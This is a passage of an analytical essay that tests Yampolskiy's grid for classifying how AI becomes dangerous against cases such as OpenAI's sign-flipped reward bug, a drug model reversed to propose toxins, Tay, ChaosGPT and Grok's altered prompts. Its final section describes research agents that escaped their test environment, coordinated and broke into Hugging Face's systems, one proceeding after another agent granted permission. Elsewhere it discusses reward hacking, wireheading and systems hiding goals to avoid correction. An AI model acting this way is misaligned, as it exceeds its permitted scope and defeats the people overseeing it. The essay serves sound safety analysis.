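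But Yampolskiy overstates the case when he implies that sceptics have nothing to say. His own 2021 list of their objections includes the claim that malevolent AI is no worse than malevolent humans. This is a fair challenge, since people have always been able to build things that kill. In his 2016 paper, he answers it only by quoting a guess that one deranged robot could easily be a thousand times as destructive as a suicide bomber. A better answer is that people who plan atrocities usually need help from others, who may refuse, and that they need less help as machines do more of the work, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes.

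Even where the third step succeeds, it proves less than Yampolskiy wants. It shows that AI safety research would still have a problem to study if every accident turned out to be avoidable, which is useful against someone who thinks the whole field is a waste of money. But it gives a reader who thinks that Loosemore is wrong and that the accidents are real no reason to rank malice above accident.

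### Whose purpose

Whether a danger counts as "On Purpose" depends on whose intent is considered, such as the designer's, an intruder's or the user's. For example, a thief may deliberately exploit a security hole that the designer left in a program by mistake.

Yampolskiy defines the column for deliberate danger only by "deliberate actions", so the actions can be anyone's. Pistono and Yampolskiy, writing within months of the workshop, classify malevolent systems by whether the outcome was intentional "on the part of the designer". They therefore list software that its makers failed to protect from hackers alongside bugs and other unintended problems. If a hacker reverses the goal of a cancer-curing system, the danger is deliberate under Yampolskiy's grid but seems unintentional under Pistono and Yampolskiy's classification, because the designers wanted to cure cancer.

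Companies that build AI tend to draw this distinction in yet another way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines misuse as a user's intentional harm "against the intent of the developer". This definition excludes malicious developers, who worry Yampolskiy most.

A coder can sensibly judge intent by the person whose act let the danger into the system, because the timing row already goes by that act. In the case of the hole and the thief, the hole gets a letter from By Mistake, and any change the thief then makes to the system gets its own letter from On Purpose. The thought-reading interface in cell d tests this rule. It is a mistake, probably the designer's, because the danger got in when a designer let the machine act on thoughts that the user had not approved. The result reflects the user's purpose in a weak sense, since the user had the wish that the machine carries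 out, but the user never decided anything.

### Meaning to build it and meaning harm

A person can build a machine deliberately without meaning it to hurt anyone, or can mean it to hurt some people and believe this is right. Yampolskiy's examples do not treat these cases consistently.

Yampolskiy puts military robots in cell a, which covers AI made dangerous on purpose before deployment. Their engineers mean to build a machine that can kill, but many of them presumably believe it will defend their country, so a deliberate design qualifies even without malice. His main argument, however, is about "artificial evil", and the robots fit that description only if one already disapproves of them. This makes his closing question, how to tell a malevolent AI from a somewhat better weapon, awkward for him. If every weapon counts, deliberately dangerous AI is common and governments pay for it openly,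 but counting only evil designs excludes most of the examples he calls the main type.

His other example suggests the opposite. He imagines that the Islamic State correctly designs an AI to enforce Sharia law, and that the West correctly designs one to enforce liberal democracy. Each AI would look malevolent to the other side. Yampolskiy classifies both as mistakes, in cell c, although he says they work as intended. The only mistake he can mean is that the designers failed to make something everyone would accept, which is an odd standard for a system designed to impose one side's rules.

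The drone and the enforcement system seem alike in every way that matters here. The designers of both got what they wanted, and the people subjected to them regard them as threats. Yampolskiy puts one in cell a and the other in cell c without explaining the difference.

One way to treat these cases alike is to ask whether whoever introduced the danger intended the system to have the property that makes it dangerous. Armies intend their robots to kill, and both sets of enforcers intend their systems to coerce, so these cases go in cell a. A note records whether that person also meant harm, and who considers it harm. The classification then doesn't depend on politics, since two coders who disagree about a war can still agree that a missile is meant to explode. The AI Risk Repository similarly records who caused a risk separately from whether they intended it.

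Noting that an AI's makers had heard warnings matters most when they neither wanted harm nor took care to avoid it. Criminal law has long distinguished people who intend harm from those who knowingly risk it, but the grid has only two columns for human causes. Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of possible creators of malevolent AI includes "AI risk deniers" who ignore caution to show that there is nothing to fear. If one of their systems does damage, they will have created it believing it was safe, so under the rule above it belongs in By Mistake, with a note about the warnings. The same paper gives swearing computers, presumably Watson, as an early example of premeditated hazardous AI, a description that fits poorly because Watson had only learned from bad data.

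Research that can serve good and bad ends strains the rule further. A biological model's knowledge makes it useful to a doctor and dangerous in the hands of a poisoner, and its developers certainly meant it to have that knowledge. A coder who stopped there would put every powerful research tool in cell a. It seems better to wait for the poisoner, whose harmful order belongs in cell b, and to record the release as a condition that made the order possible. Writing about responsibility for such research, Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) argues for moving beyond a narrow focus on intent and looking at how people organise, govern and reward the work. An institution can make harm likely although nobody in it wishes for harm, and the On Purpose column will never show this. (Structural risks, such as a race between developers, are a larger version of the same gap.)

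### One reversed sign, several cells

Comparing cases with the same fault but different origins shows most clearly what the columns measure. In Yampolskiy's example for cell b, a hacker reverses the score of a system built to cure cancer. Since then, someone has reversed a score by accident, and someone else has done it deliberately without wanting to hurt anyone.

The accident happened at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers trained a language model to continue excerpts from books in a "positive and happy" way. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the language model then practised producing text that the second model would rate highly. To keep the text readable, the researchers subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from natural language. Roughly, the training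 score was

$$r - \beta K,$$

where $r$ is the predicted rating, $K$ is the distance from natural language, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole score would give $-r + \beta K$, which rewards obvious gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model was maximising $-r - \beta K$. Its English stayed fluent, but training pushed it towards the content that people would rate lowest. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers, who describe the result as "maximally bad output", were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

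This case belongs in cell c, since the error entered during training and nobody intended it. It also counts against the second step of Yampolskiy's argument. He fears deliberate designers because they can make a system as unfriendly as possible, yet here an editing error pushed a system about as far from its purpose as the training could take it. The stakes were small, and one bug proves little about future systems, but people can produce the worst case without aiming at it. The researchers noticed the problem as soon as they looked, whereas a saboteur would have tried to hide anything unusual.

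Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines, carried out the deliberate reversal. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak about how others might misuse such software. Its researchers had never considered the question. To prepare, they reversed one function of their program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it, and within hours it had proposed thousands of highly toxic molecules. Nobody made any of the molecules. The researchers and their co-authors published the episode as a warning to their field.

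The researchers meant to create the dangerous property, so the exercise counts as On Purpose, and it goes in cell a because nobody relied on the reversed version for real work. That puts a public warning in the same cell as a terrorist's weapon. If the On Purpose column were reserved for people who want to do harm, the exercise would have no cell, because the researchers acted with care and By Mistake is plainly wrong. In a final, invented case, a hospital manager tells a scheduling system to "maximise" waiting times when she means "minimise".

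| Who reverses the score | Meant to reverse it? | Meant harm? | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's researchers, to prepare a warning | Yes | No | a |
| A hacker who attacks a working medical system | Yes | Yes | b |
| OpenAI's researchers, through a bug in their code | No | No | c |
| A hospital manager who types the wrong word | No | No | d |

A model can become dangerous without any change to its code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment on a reward model, which predicts human ratings in training like OpenAI's. Further training on 1,000 harmful examples from one subject area inverted the model's preferences in seven other areas as well. The case would belong in cell a if someone planted such examples in a company's data before release, and in cell c if the company collected them without checking. The data and the resulting model could be identical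 either way, so an investigator who had only the model could not tell which column applied.

The investigator would need evidence about people, such as who supplied the data and what they knew. This evidence is worth gathering because accidents and deliberate misuse need different remedies. After its accident, OpenAI's team suggested something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, so that any labeler who saw something wrong could halt the training. The drug researchers recommended controls on access to models and a hotline for reporting people who develop toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. A cord would have ended OpenAI's accident in minutes, but it would not stop someone who wants the harmful output.

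## Causes in the surroundings and in the system itself

Cells e to h cover dangers that Yampolskiy does not blame on a person. Cells e and f make up the Environment column, and cells g and h make up the Independently column. Many of the examples in these columns would fit another column at least as well.

### Minds nobody designed, and broken hardware

Yampolskiy expects people to design or evolve most advanced AI, but cell e covers the possibility of a complete system from an unknown source. Besides the signal from space, he suggests that researchers might search at random through the space of possible minds or use a Levin search, which runs all possible programs in parallel and gives the shorter ones more computing time. They might also upload an animal's mind, or learn to run "junk" DNA as computer code and accidentally get something intelligent.

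Cell f covers hardware errors. A manufacturing defect or a cosmic ray occasionally flips a bit in a device, and Yampolskiy compares the result to a mutation in a living organism.

The Environment category includes both alien programs and faulty chips, which share only that nobody designed the danger. An alien program arrives with whatever goals its makers gave it, while a faulty chip damages a system that may have been fine. People can refuse to run an unknown program, but they can't choose whether cosmic rays hit a chip. Environment therefore holds the cases that the other columns leave out, and its size depends on how strictly the person classifying cases applies those columns.

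Every example in cell e requires somebody to run the system. Astronomers who run an unknown program on an ordinary computer have made a mistake in the usual sense of the word. Yampolskiy classifies a very similar act, uploading an unvetted human, as a mistake in cell c, but he puts uploading an animal under Environment in cell e, even though the engineers skip the same check in both cases. Faulty chips are also hard to classify, because a manufacturing defect is usually a manufacturer's error, although not an error in the design of the AI.

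A coder can deal with this by choosing Environment last, only when no act or error by anyone building, running or using the AI explains how the danger got in. The cosmic ray stays in the column, and so does a chip that fails despite proper testing. Most of cell e moves to By Mistake. (The team behind the AI Risk Repository went further and removed Environment as a kind of intent.)

### One bit against billions of parameters

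To show how a flipped bit could matter, Yampolskiy imagines a system with "a single flag bit responsible for its friendly nature". In ordinary software, a single bit could record whether a product's safety filter is on. But a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, which training adjusts together, and no engineer sets one of them to mean "friendly". To make such a model unfriendly, a random flip would have to change its aims while leaving its abilities intact, which seems much less likely than breaking it.

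A single flip can still do a lot to a single number. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which eight bits, numbered from 0 to 7, hold the exponent. As Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, explain, flipping exponent bit $j$ of a value $g$ changes its size by

$$\frac{|g_{\text{flipped}}|}{|g|} = \begin{cases} 2^{2^j} & \text{if the bit was } 0,\\ 2^{-2^j} & \text{if the bit was } 1,\end{cases}$$

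as long as both values are finite. The top exponent bit of 0.001 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the number by $2^{128}$ and gives about $3.4 \times 10^{35}$. In a number of 2 or more the top bit is already 1, and the same flip shrinks the number to almost nothing.

Engineers call such errors silent data corruption when the hardware gives a wrong result without warning, and they are routine in large training runs. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to these errors, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. The usual cause is a hidden defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after enough wear, so cosmic rays probably cause few of them.

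To study real faults, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. Their software made all healthy servers produce exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. On the worst server, almost 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three servers made no errors in that test. In the worst case, the errors changed the gradient, the correction that each training step applies to the parameters, by only 5.1% of its size.

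Small errors still added up when the researchers trained models from scratch. The loss (the measure of prediction error) was nearly identical on faulty and healthy servers, but the parameters drifted steadily apart. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model quickly drifted too. Most of the models drifted at similar rates however often their servers made errors, which suggests that an error mainly changes the path training takes.

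The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, the model from the healthy server scored 90.8%, and most of those from faulty servers scored within a point of that. One scored zero because its loss jumped near the end of training and it had no time to recover. The others disagreed with the healthy server's model on at most about 6% of answers, no more than when the researchers shuffled the training data differently (6.7%). If an error like this produced an unfriendly model, an unlucky shuffle might have done so too, so it would be hard to attribute the result to the hardware alone.

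Xia and colleagues deliberately inserted faults into two small language models, with 124 million and 135 million parameters, which let them compare different parts of a model. In 1% of training steps, they corrupted 100,000 values in one component, flipping four bits in each. One run lasted about 800 steps, so it included roughly three million flipped bits, far more than a cosmic ray would cause.

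Most faults in the calculations that produce a prediction caused a visible jump in the loss, which faded as later steps corrected it. Faults in the queries and keys, the values a model uses to decide which earlier words matter for the one it is processing, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviations at the end of training. Recalculating the queries and keys and comparing the results catches these faults, and the researchers' full set of protections increases the running time by 1.65% to 6.76%. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), which also simulates faults, likewise finds that the damage depends on which bit flips and in which calculation.

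These experiments measured loss and accuracy, not goals, so they can't rule out Yampolskiy's scenario. Some models broke, some recovered and some ended up slightly different, but there was no sign of a single bit that controlled friendliness. The closest real case to his flag bit is OpenAI's reversed-reward accident, in which a wrong sign in the training code produced a fluent but obscene model. The sign stayed wrong for the whole run, so training had time to adjust the parameters to it. A cosmic ray could have the same effect only if it hit a stored setting that the code read at every step.

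The experiments also show a case missing from Yampolskiy's examples, a hardware fault that corrupts a model during training. He mentions hardware faults only after deployment, in cell f, but this one enters before deployment and belongs in cell e. It may be the more serious case for large language models, since training can build an error into the parameters that every user then receives.

### What counts as a system changing itself

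Yampolskiy limits internal causes to "self-modifications originating in the system itself", but at the start of cell h he describes the column more loosely as "independent causes of AI misbehavior". That could include anything that goes wrong without an outsider's help. Most of his examples fit only the looser description.

| Example | Source of the danger | Self-modification? |
|---|---|---|
| A seed AI improves itself and comes to pursue its own goals (g) | Its changes to itself | Yes |
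| An advanced system removes its friendliness mechanisms (h) | Its changes to itself | Yes |
| A system becomes addicted to reward (h) | A badly designed reward, or tampering with the reward | Sometimes |
| Watson swears (h) | Bad data | No |
| Individually safe systems become dangerous as a group (h) | The way they interact | No |
| A system's internal modules fight over sub-goals (h) | The way the goals fit together | Only if the system created the modules |
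| A system pretends to be benign for years (h) | Whatever gave it the hidden goal | Only if it gave itself the goal |

Addiction to reward is the hardest case to classify. Yampolskiy expects systems that maximise a score to fall into the same indulgences as people, including wireheading, in which a system stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing the task. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute its camera detects no dirt. If it covers the camera, it has changed nothing about itself, and the designers' mistake was to reward a clean picture instead of a clean floor. If it edits its own software to set its score to the maximum, it has modified itself, and by the definition only this second case belongs in Independently.

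Learning from bad data changes a system's parameters, but the change comes from a procedure that engineers built and data that somebody else produced. Yampolskiy compares such a system to "a human raised by wolves", whose behavior people would attribute to the surroundings. Under the rule of choosing Environment last, most such cases still go in the two columns for human causes.

Yampolskiy is right that a group of systems can be dangerous when its members are safe, and nothing inside any one system has to change. For example, if one shop's pricing program always charges 1% less than a rival shop, and the rival's program always charges 27% more than the first, each rule is harmless alone, but together they multiply the price by $0.99 \times 1.27 \approx 1.26$ every round. The price rises about tenfold in ten rounds. But each program is part of the other's surroundings, so Environment describes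 the cause better than Independently if nobody could have foreseen the interaction. If the shops should have tested for it, the cause was a mistake.

Pretended good behaviour explains only why nobody noticed a system's hidden goal, so it does not count as a cause. A system that waits for years and then takes over can run exactly the same code throughout, because only its opportunity changes. To classify such a system, the coder needs to know where the hidden goal came from. A saboteur could have planted it (cell a), a design error could have produced it (cell c), or the system could have acquired it while rewriting itself (cell g).

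Cell g has a related problem. Besides new goals, it covers Yampolskiy's worry that open-ended self-improvement will need more and more resources, at the expense of life on Earth. But he lists the question-answering program that seizes computing power as a mistake, in cell d. The two systems could take over the same data centre in the same way, and would belong in different columns only because one did so to improve itself and the other to answer questions.

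A strict coder would therefore move most of cell h out of the "independently" column. Strict coding is better for counting causes, because the loose sense of "independently" can describe almost any AI failure in which no person was visibly involved at the last moment.

### An unwanted goal from ordinary training

The hardest case to place in these columns is a model that acquires an unwanted goal in ordinary training, without anyone planting the goal or the model editing itself. This is now a central worry in AI safety.

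Suppose engineers train a system to find its way out of mazes and reward it only when it gets out. In every training maze, the exit happens to be a green door. Getting out and going to green things earn the same reward, and the system learns to go to green things. After release, it encounters a maze with a green wall and walks into the wall. The reward was correct, the code had no bugs, and the system did what it had learned in training.

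The argument for By Mistake is that people made all the choices that led to this outcome. They chose the mazes, the reward and the training method, and more varied mazes would have separated the two goals. The training procedure changed the system, which did not decide to change itself. Yampolskiy's examples support this reading, because cell c includes "goals misaligned with human values". This placement also draws attention to people who can do something about the problem.

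The argument for classifying an unwanted goal learned in training under Independently is that no one chose it or wrote it down. A designer who types the wrong formula has made an identifiable error, but calling the result of training a mistake implies that someone could have known better. That is true of the mazes, but when a model learns from a large part of the internet, nobody may know how to rule out every unwanted goal, and calling the result a mistake then only labels an unsolved problem. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, the system also helps produce the experience that shapes it. If a model ever behaved well in training specifically to avoid correction, it would be influencing its own development even more directly.

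A dangerous system produced by training could also be classed under Environment. Training searches through an enormous number of possible networks until it finds one that scores well. If a random search through possible minds belongs in cell e, it is not obvious why a guided search belongs elsewhere. The best argument for placing it elsewhere is that the people running a guided search decide what it looks for, which is a reason to hold them responsible when it finds the wrong thing.

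Under the definitions, an unwanted goal from training seems to belong under By Mistake, because it is not a self-modification. A developer who skipped a standard test and one who ran every known test both get a c, so the coder would need to add a note on whether anyone knew how to prevent the goal to distinguish them. When comparing two sets of counts, the first thing to check is how each coder classified trained-in goals. If one puts them under By Mistake and the other under Independently, the coders can agree on every fact and still reach opposite conclusions about which column matters most.

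### Self-improvement in late 2026

Under the strict definition, how much belongs in the "Independently" category depends on whether systems actually modify themselves. This was speculation in 2016, but by late 2026 there were experiments, and laboratories were measuring AI's share of their own research.

The most literal case is Self-Rewriting, an experiment described in Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a long review on a Chinese technology site. A model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters and improved for eight consecutive rounds, gaining 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. It also repaired a damaged copy, raising its score on an image test from 7% to 70%. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse, and those that got worse are real, though harmless, examples of the mechanism behind cell g.

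Most other systems in the review change the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, rather than the model itself. One of them, ELITE, raised its score on a programming benchmark from 60.0% to 85.6% this way. Wen (2026) concludes in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, that systems can keep useful changes to themselves and sometimes get better at making further ones, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that is unrestricted or reliably speeds up.

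The laboratories' figures cover the broader case of AI helping people build the next AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. Anthropic reported no work at the top level of the scale, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, requires a system to find a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution and put it into use without any human involvement. The company took these measurements itself, using internal records such as Slack messages.

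A large share of AI-led work does not mean that progress will feed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers and computing power stopped growing. In simplified notation, their condition is

$$r \times u \times c > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a given level of ability requires) divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, so $r = 1$. $c$ is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate it at 6.5. The unknown $u$ is the extra research effort that one more index point makes possible, and it has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

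Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate $u$ from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the productivity benefit was not clearly above zero. Since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4, this comes to 9% a point. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true value may be even lower. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be strengthening.

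The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Their table of evidence includes a newer estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure makes $r$ about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to roughly 7%, below their 9%. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Their result is a reasonable best guess, but it would be unwise to rely much on the gap between 9% and 15%.

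Newer evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. In November 2026 METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned, based on 11 weeks of work with confidential material. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that more computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. METR credited AI with about 80% of it, though with substantial uncertainty. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training entirely on its own. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful and was about to sell shares to the public.

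METR's finding is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. AI can nearly double the speed of research without each gain being large enough to produce a bigger one. Progress would then settle at a faster pace or slow down again unless people kept adding researchers and chips. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts recursive self-improvement for a similar reason. He told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

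Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and anyone classifying cases has to answer this before using the column. When Claude writes training code for a later Claude, it is changing a different model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) avoids the problem by treating AI models and the training, testing and deployment of their successors as one system. That works for studying the speed of progress but not for the grid. If a company's development process is part of the system, an engineer's typing error is an internal cause, and hardly anything is left under By Mistake.

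It makes more sense to count a change as internal only if an AI system started it, it affected that system or its direct successor, and no person specified or approved it. The 27-billion-parameter model's edits qualify if the researchers let the model choose them. If Claude puts a bug into its successor's training code while an engineer supervises, the case belongs in By Mistake, with a note that an AI wrote the code. The same bug would belong in Independently if nobody supervised. In practice the two cases may differ little, because an engineer who approves thousands of changes a day can't have read them all.

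## Classifying real cases step by step

A coder can combine the rules for the rows and columns into one procedure. Another coder could reasonably change the steps below, but it matters more that two people classifying the same cases follow the same steps.

1. Fix the system and the harm. Name the version of the system and write one sentence on what it did and to whom. If two models took part, make two entries.
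2. Date the flaw, its activation and the harm, that is, when the danger got in, when it first changed the system's behaviour and when it first hurt somebody.
3. Name each person or organisation that contributed, and write down what each of them intended. Use their own statements where these exist, and note any reason they had to shade the truth.
4. Choose a cell by the rule below.
5. Record the runner-up and the fact that decided against it.
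6. Give the same documents to a second person, who classifies the case without seeing the first answer.
7. Compare the answers. For each disagreement, find the earliest step at which the two coders parted.

Several things usually go wrong at once, so in step 4 the coder should classify the event that gave the system its harmful property and list the others as conditions that made the harm possible. The row is pre-deployment if that event came before anyone relied on this version of the system for real work, and post-deployment otherwise.

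To choose the column, the coder applies three tests in order and stops at the first that fits. If a person caused the event and intended the system to have the harmful property, the case goes under On Purpose. If an AI system changed itself or its direct successor in a way that nobody specified or approved, the case goes under Independently. If an act or omission by someone building, running or using the system explains the event, the case goes under By Mistake. All remaining cases go under Environment.

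Coders should also be free to answer "unknown". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, has a field for the probable level of intent. Of the 100 incidents with an entry in that field, 24 are marked "unclear". Coders who have to choose a column for every case will guess in some of them, and the results won't show which answers were guesses.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, less than six weeks after Yampolskiy presented the grid, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. The company removed it within 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*.

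The dates are easy to establish because the users' campaign, the change in Tay's behaviour and the offence to its readers all fell within a day of the launch. Step 3 is harder. Some users set out to make Tay abusive, while Microsoft wanted a friendly chatbot. Peter Lee, a vice president at the company, apologised for tweets that did not represent "how we designed Tay". He blamed some users for a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but admitted that Microsoft had made a critical oversight in failing to prepare for it.

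Lee's statement supports placing the case in two cells. The attack belongs in cell b, where Yampolskiy includes people who purposefully feed a working system false information. The oversight belongs in cell c, because the vulnerability was there before launch. Asking what would have prevented the abuse doesn't help choose between the cells, since either better-behaved users or a better filter would have prevented it.

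Under the rule for step 4, Tay goes in cell b, with cell c as the runner-up. The vulnerability allowed users to make Tay abusive, and they did so deliberately. If Tay had picked up the same language from people who were only chatting, nobody would have intended the result and Tay would go in cell c. Microsoft had an obvious interest in stressing the attack, but reporters also described trolls teaching Tay racist statements, so the evidence of intent does not rest on Lee's word alone.

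Yampolskiy might have put Tay in cell h, as he did Watson's swearing. But neither Tay nor Watson modified itself in the sense that the column requires.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. The agent ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that had been public for about a week. Users gave Auto-GPT a name, a role and a list of goals, and it repeatedly prompted a language model to plan and carry out steps towards those goals. The anonymous user, who had chosen the name ChaosGPT, published a recording of the agent at work. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined to help.

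This is very close to the "just add goals" software that Yampolskiy, writing about cell b, expected to make harmful orders easy. Seven years later a person with no special skill could type in five goals and press a key. The forecast was right about how easy it would be to give the order. It left open what would happen next, and in 2023 very little did, because the models of the time could not do much with such a goal. (That says nothing about what a more capable agent would do with the same instructions.)

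ChaosGPT did no known damage beyond unpleasant tweets, so its harm should be recorded as "attempted" in step 1. The case still belongs in the grid because the grid classifies how systems become dangerous, and a failed attempt can show that as well as a successful one.

ChaosGPT goes in cell b because its user supplied only what Auto-GPT asks every user to supply, and typing in goals is ordinary use of an existing system. Cell a is the next-best choice, since someone could argue that ChaosGPT was a new system that its maker designed to be destructive and that was dangerous before its first run. Some press reports called it a modified version of Auto-GPT. If the user had rewritten the program to make it more dangerous, it would have been a new system and would belong in cell a.

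The user may have been joking or trying to make a point about safety, but this doesn't affect the column, because the user certainly meant the agent to pursue destruction. Whether the user also wanted anyone to die goes in the notes as unknown.

### Grok's changed instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok follows a system prompt, written instructions that its developers place ahead of every conversation. In 2025, changes to this prompt went wrong in public several times. Going by xAI's explanations, two of these incidents belong in different cells of Yampolskiy's classification.

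On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to a statement from xAI reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It said the change had circumvented its review process and promised new checks on employees' changes to the prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

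The July failure was worse. Grok praised Hitler, and according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting. This time xAI blamed an update to its own code late on 7 July, which had brought obsolete instructions back into use. Musk emphasised instead that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which made it easy to manipulate.

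When the company ships an update through its usual process, a flaw in that update belongs in the top row, even though people were already using the chatbot. The update makes a new version, and the flaw got in before that version ran. If someone slips an edit past the company's checks, it is better to put it in the bottom row as tampering with the version already running, like the hacker's reversal of the cancer-curing system, because the company had no chance to catch the problem before shipping.

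The May change goes in cell b. Whoever made it probably did not expect Grok to raise the subject everywhere, but they meant to steer its political answers, and that steering was the harmful property. Cell a is the closest alternative, but cell b fits better because the edit bypassed review. If xAI's managers had approved it, the company would have shipped a deliberately slanted version, which would be a different and more troubling kind of event.

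The only evidence that the change was unauthorised is xAI's own statement, and the company had an interest in saying so. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when an engineer told Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation. Two such episodes in three months might mean that xAI's controls were weak, or that it used the explanation because it was convenient. A coder can't tell which from public statements. The sensible entry is b, with a note that it depends on an uncorroborated claim by an interested party.

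The July change goes in cell c. The runner-up is b, where the case would belong with Tay's if Musk's remark fully explained it. But manipulative users can't have caused the Nazi references that nobody had asked for, and xAI itself traced the change in behaviour to its update. Intent is still somewhat uncertain, because Musk's company had been trying to make Grok less politically correct, so somebody did mean it to be more offensive than other chatbots. But on the public evidence nobody meant it to praise Hitler, and xAI says the instructions came back into use by accident.

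### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Agents running on those models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to one research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

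METR sent two staff members and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, the contractor, Greenblatt (2026), attributes roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model needs its own entry under step 1, with its own deployment date, but the research model is the more instructive case.

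OpenAI began training new research models in May and June, and the first unauthorised communication between agents took place on 12 May, during training. The agents' activity caused an outage inside OpenAI on 4 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. So the flaw was active two months before it caused harm outside OpenAI, and it must have been introduced by 12 May.

Nobody in the list of actors wanted what happened. The people who trained the model wanted it to complete difficult tasks. The evaluators wanted to measure its hacking ability, so they had switched off some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. METR explains that the test's developers had unintentionally included tasks with no solution. These mattered a great deal. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed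 with one another were among those 198. OpenAI calls the result dangerous actions "that no human directed".

Of everything on this list, the model's readiness to go outside its assigned task caused the harm, and OpenAI found signs of it in training. In one training run that contributed to the model, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more frequent, and training then rewarded them. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. An unwanted tendency from ordinary training belongs under By Mistake, and this one arose before anyone relied on the model for real work, so the case goes in cell c.

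Two other mistakes could be chosen as the cause, and both would also be coded c. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, which suggests that the decision to test without them mattered a great deal. An internal team had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not realise what this meant. The choice of c is therefore fairly secure, though it does not show whether the cause was a training problem or a failure to pass on a warning.

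OpenAI intended its agents to be able to hack, but it told them to attack particular practice targets and did not intend them to be ready to attack a stranger. This is why the case differs from the drug researchers' deliberate search for toxic molecules.

The second-best fit is cell g, which covers systems that become dangerous through their own changes before deployment. The incident looks like a perfect example if the column is read more loosely, as "independent causes of AI misbehavior". Agents started working for the group instead of on their own tasks, and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it should not touch a real company's systems, but went ahead after another agent gave it permission and a deadline. Yampolskiy also lists, in cell h, groups of AIs that are dangerous although each member is safe.

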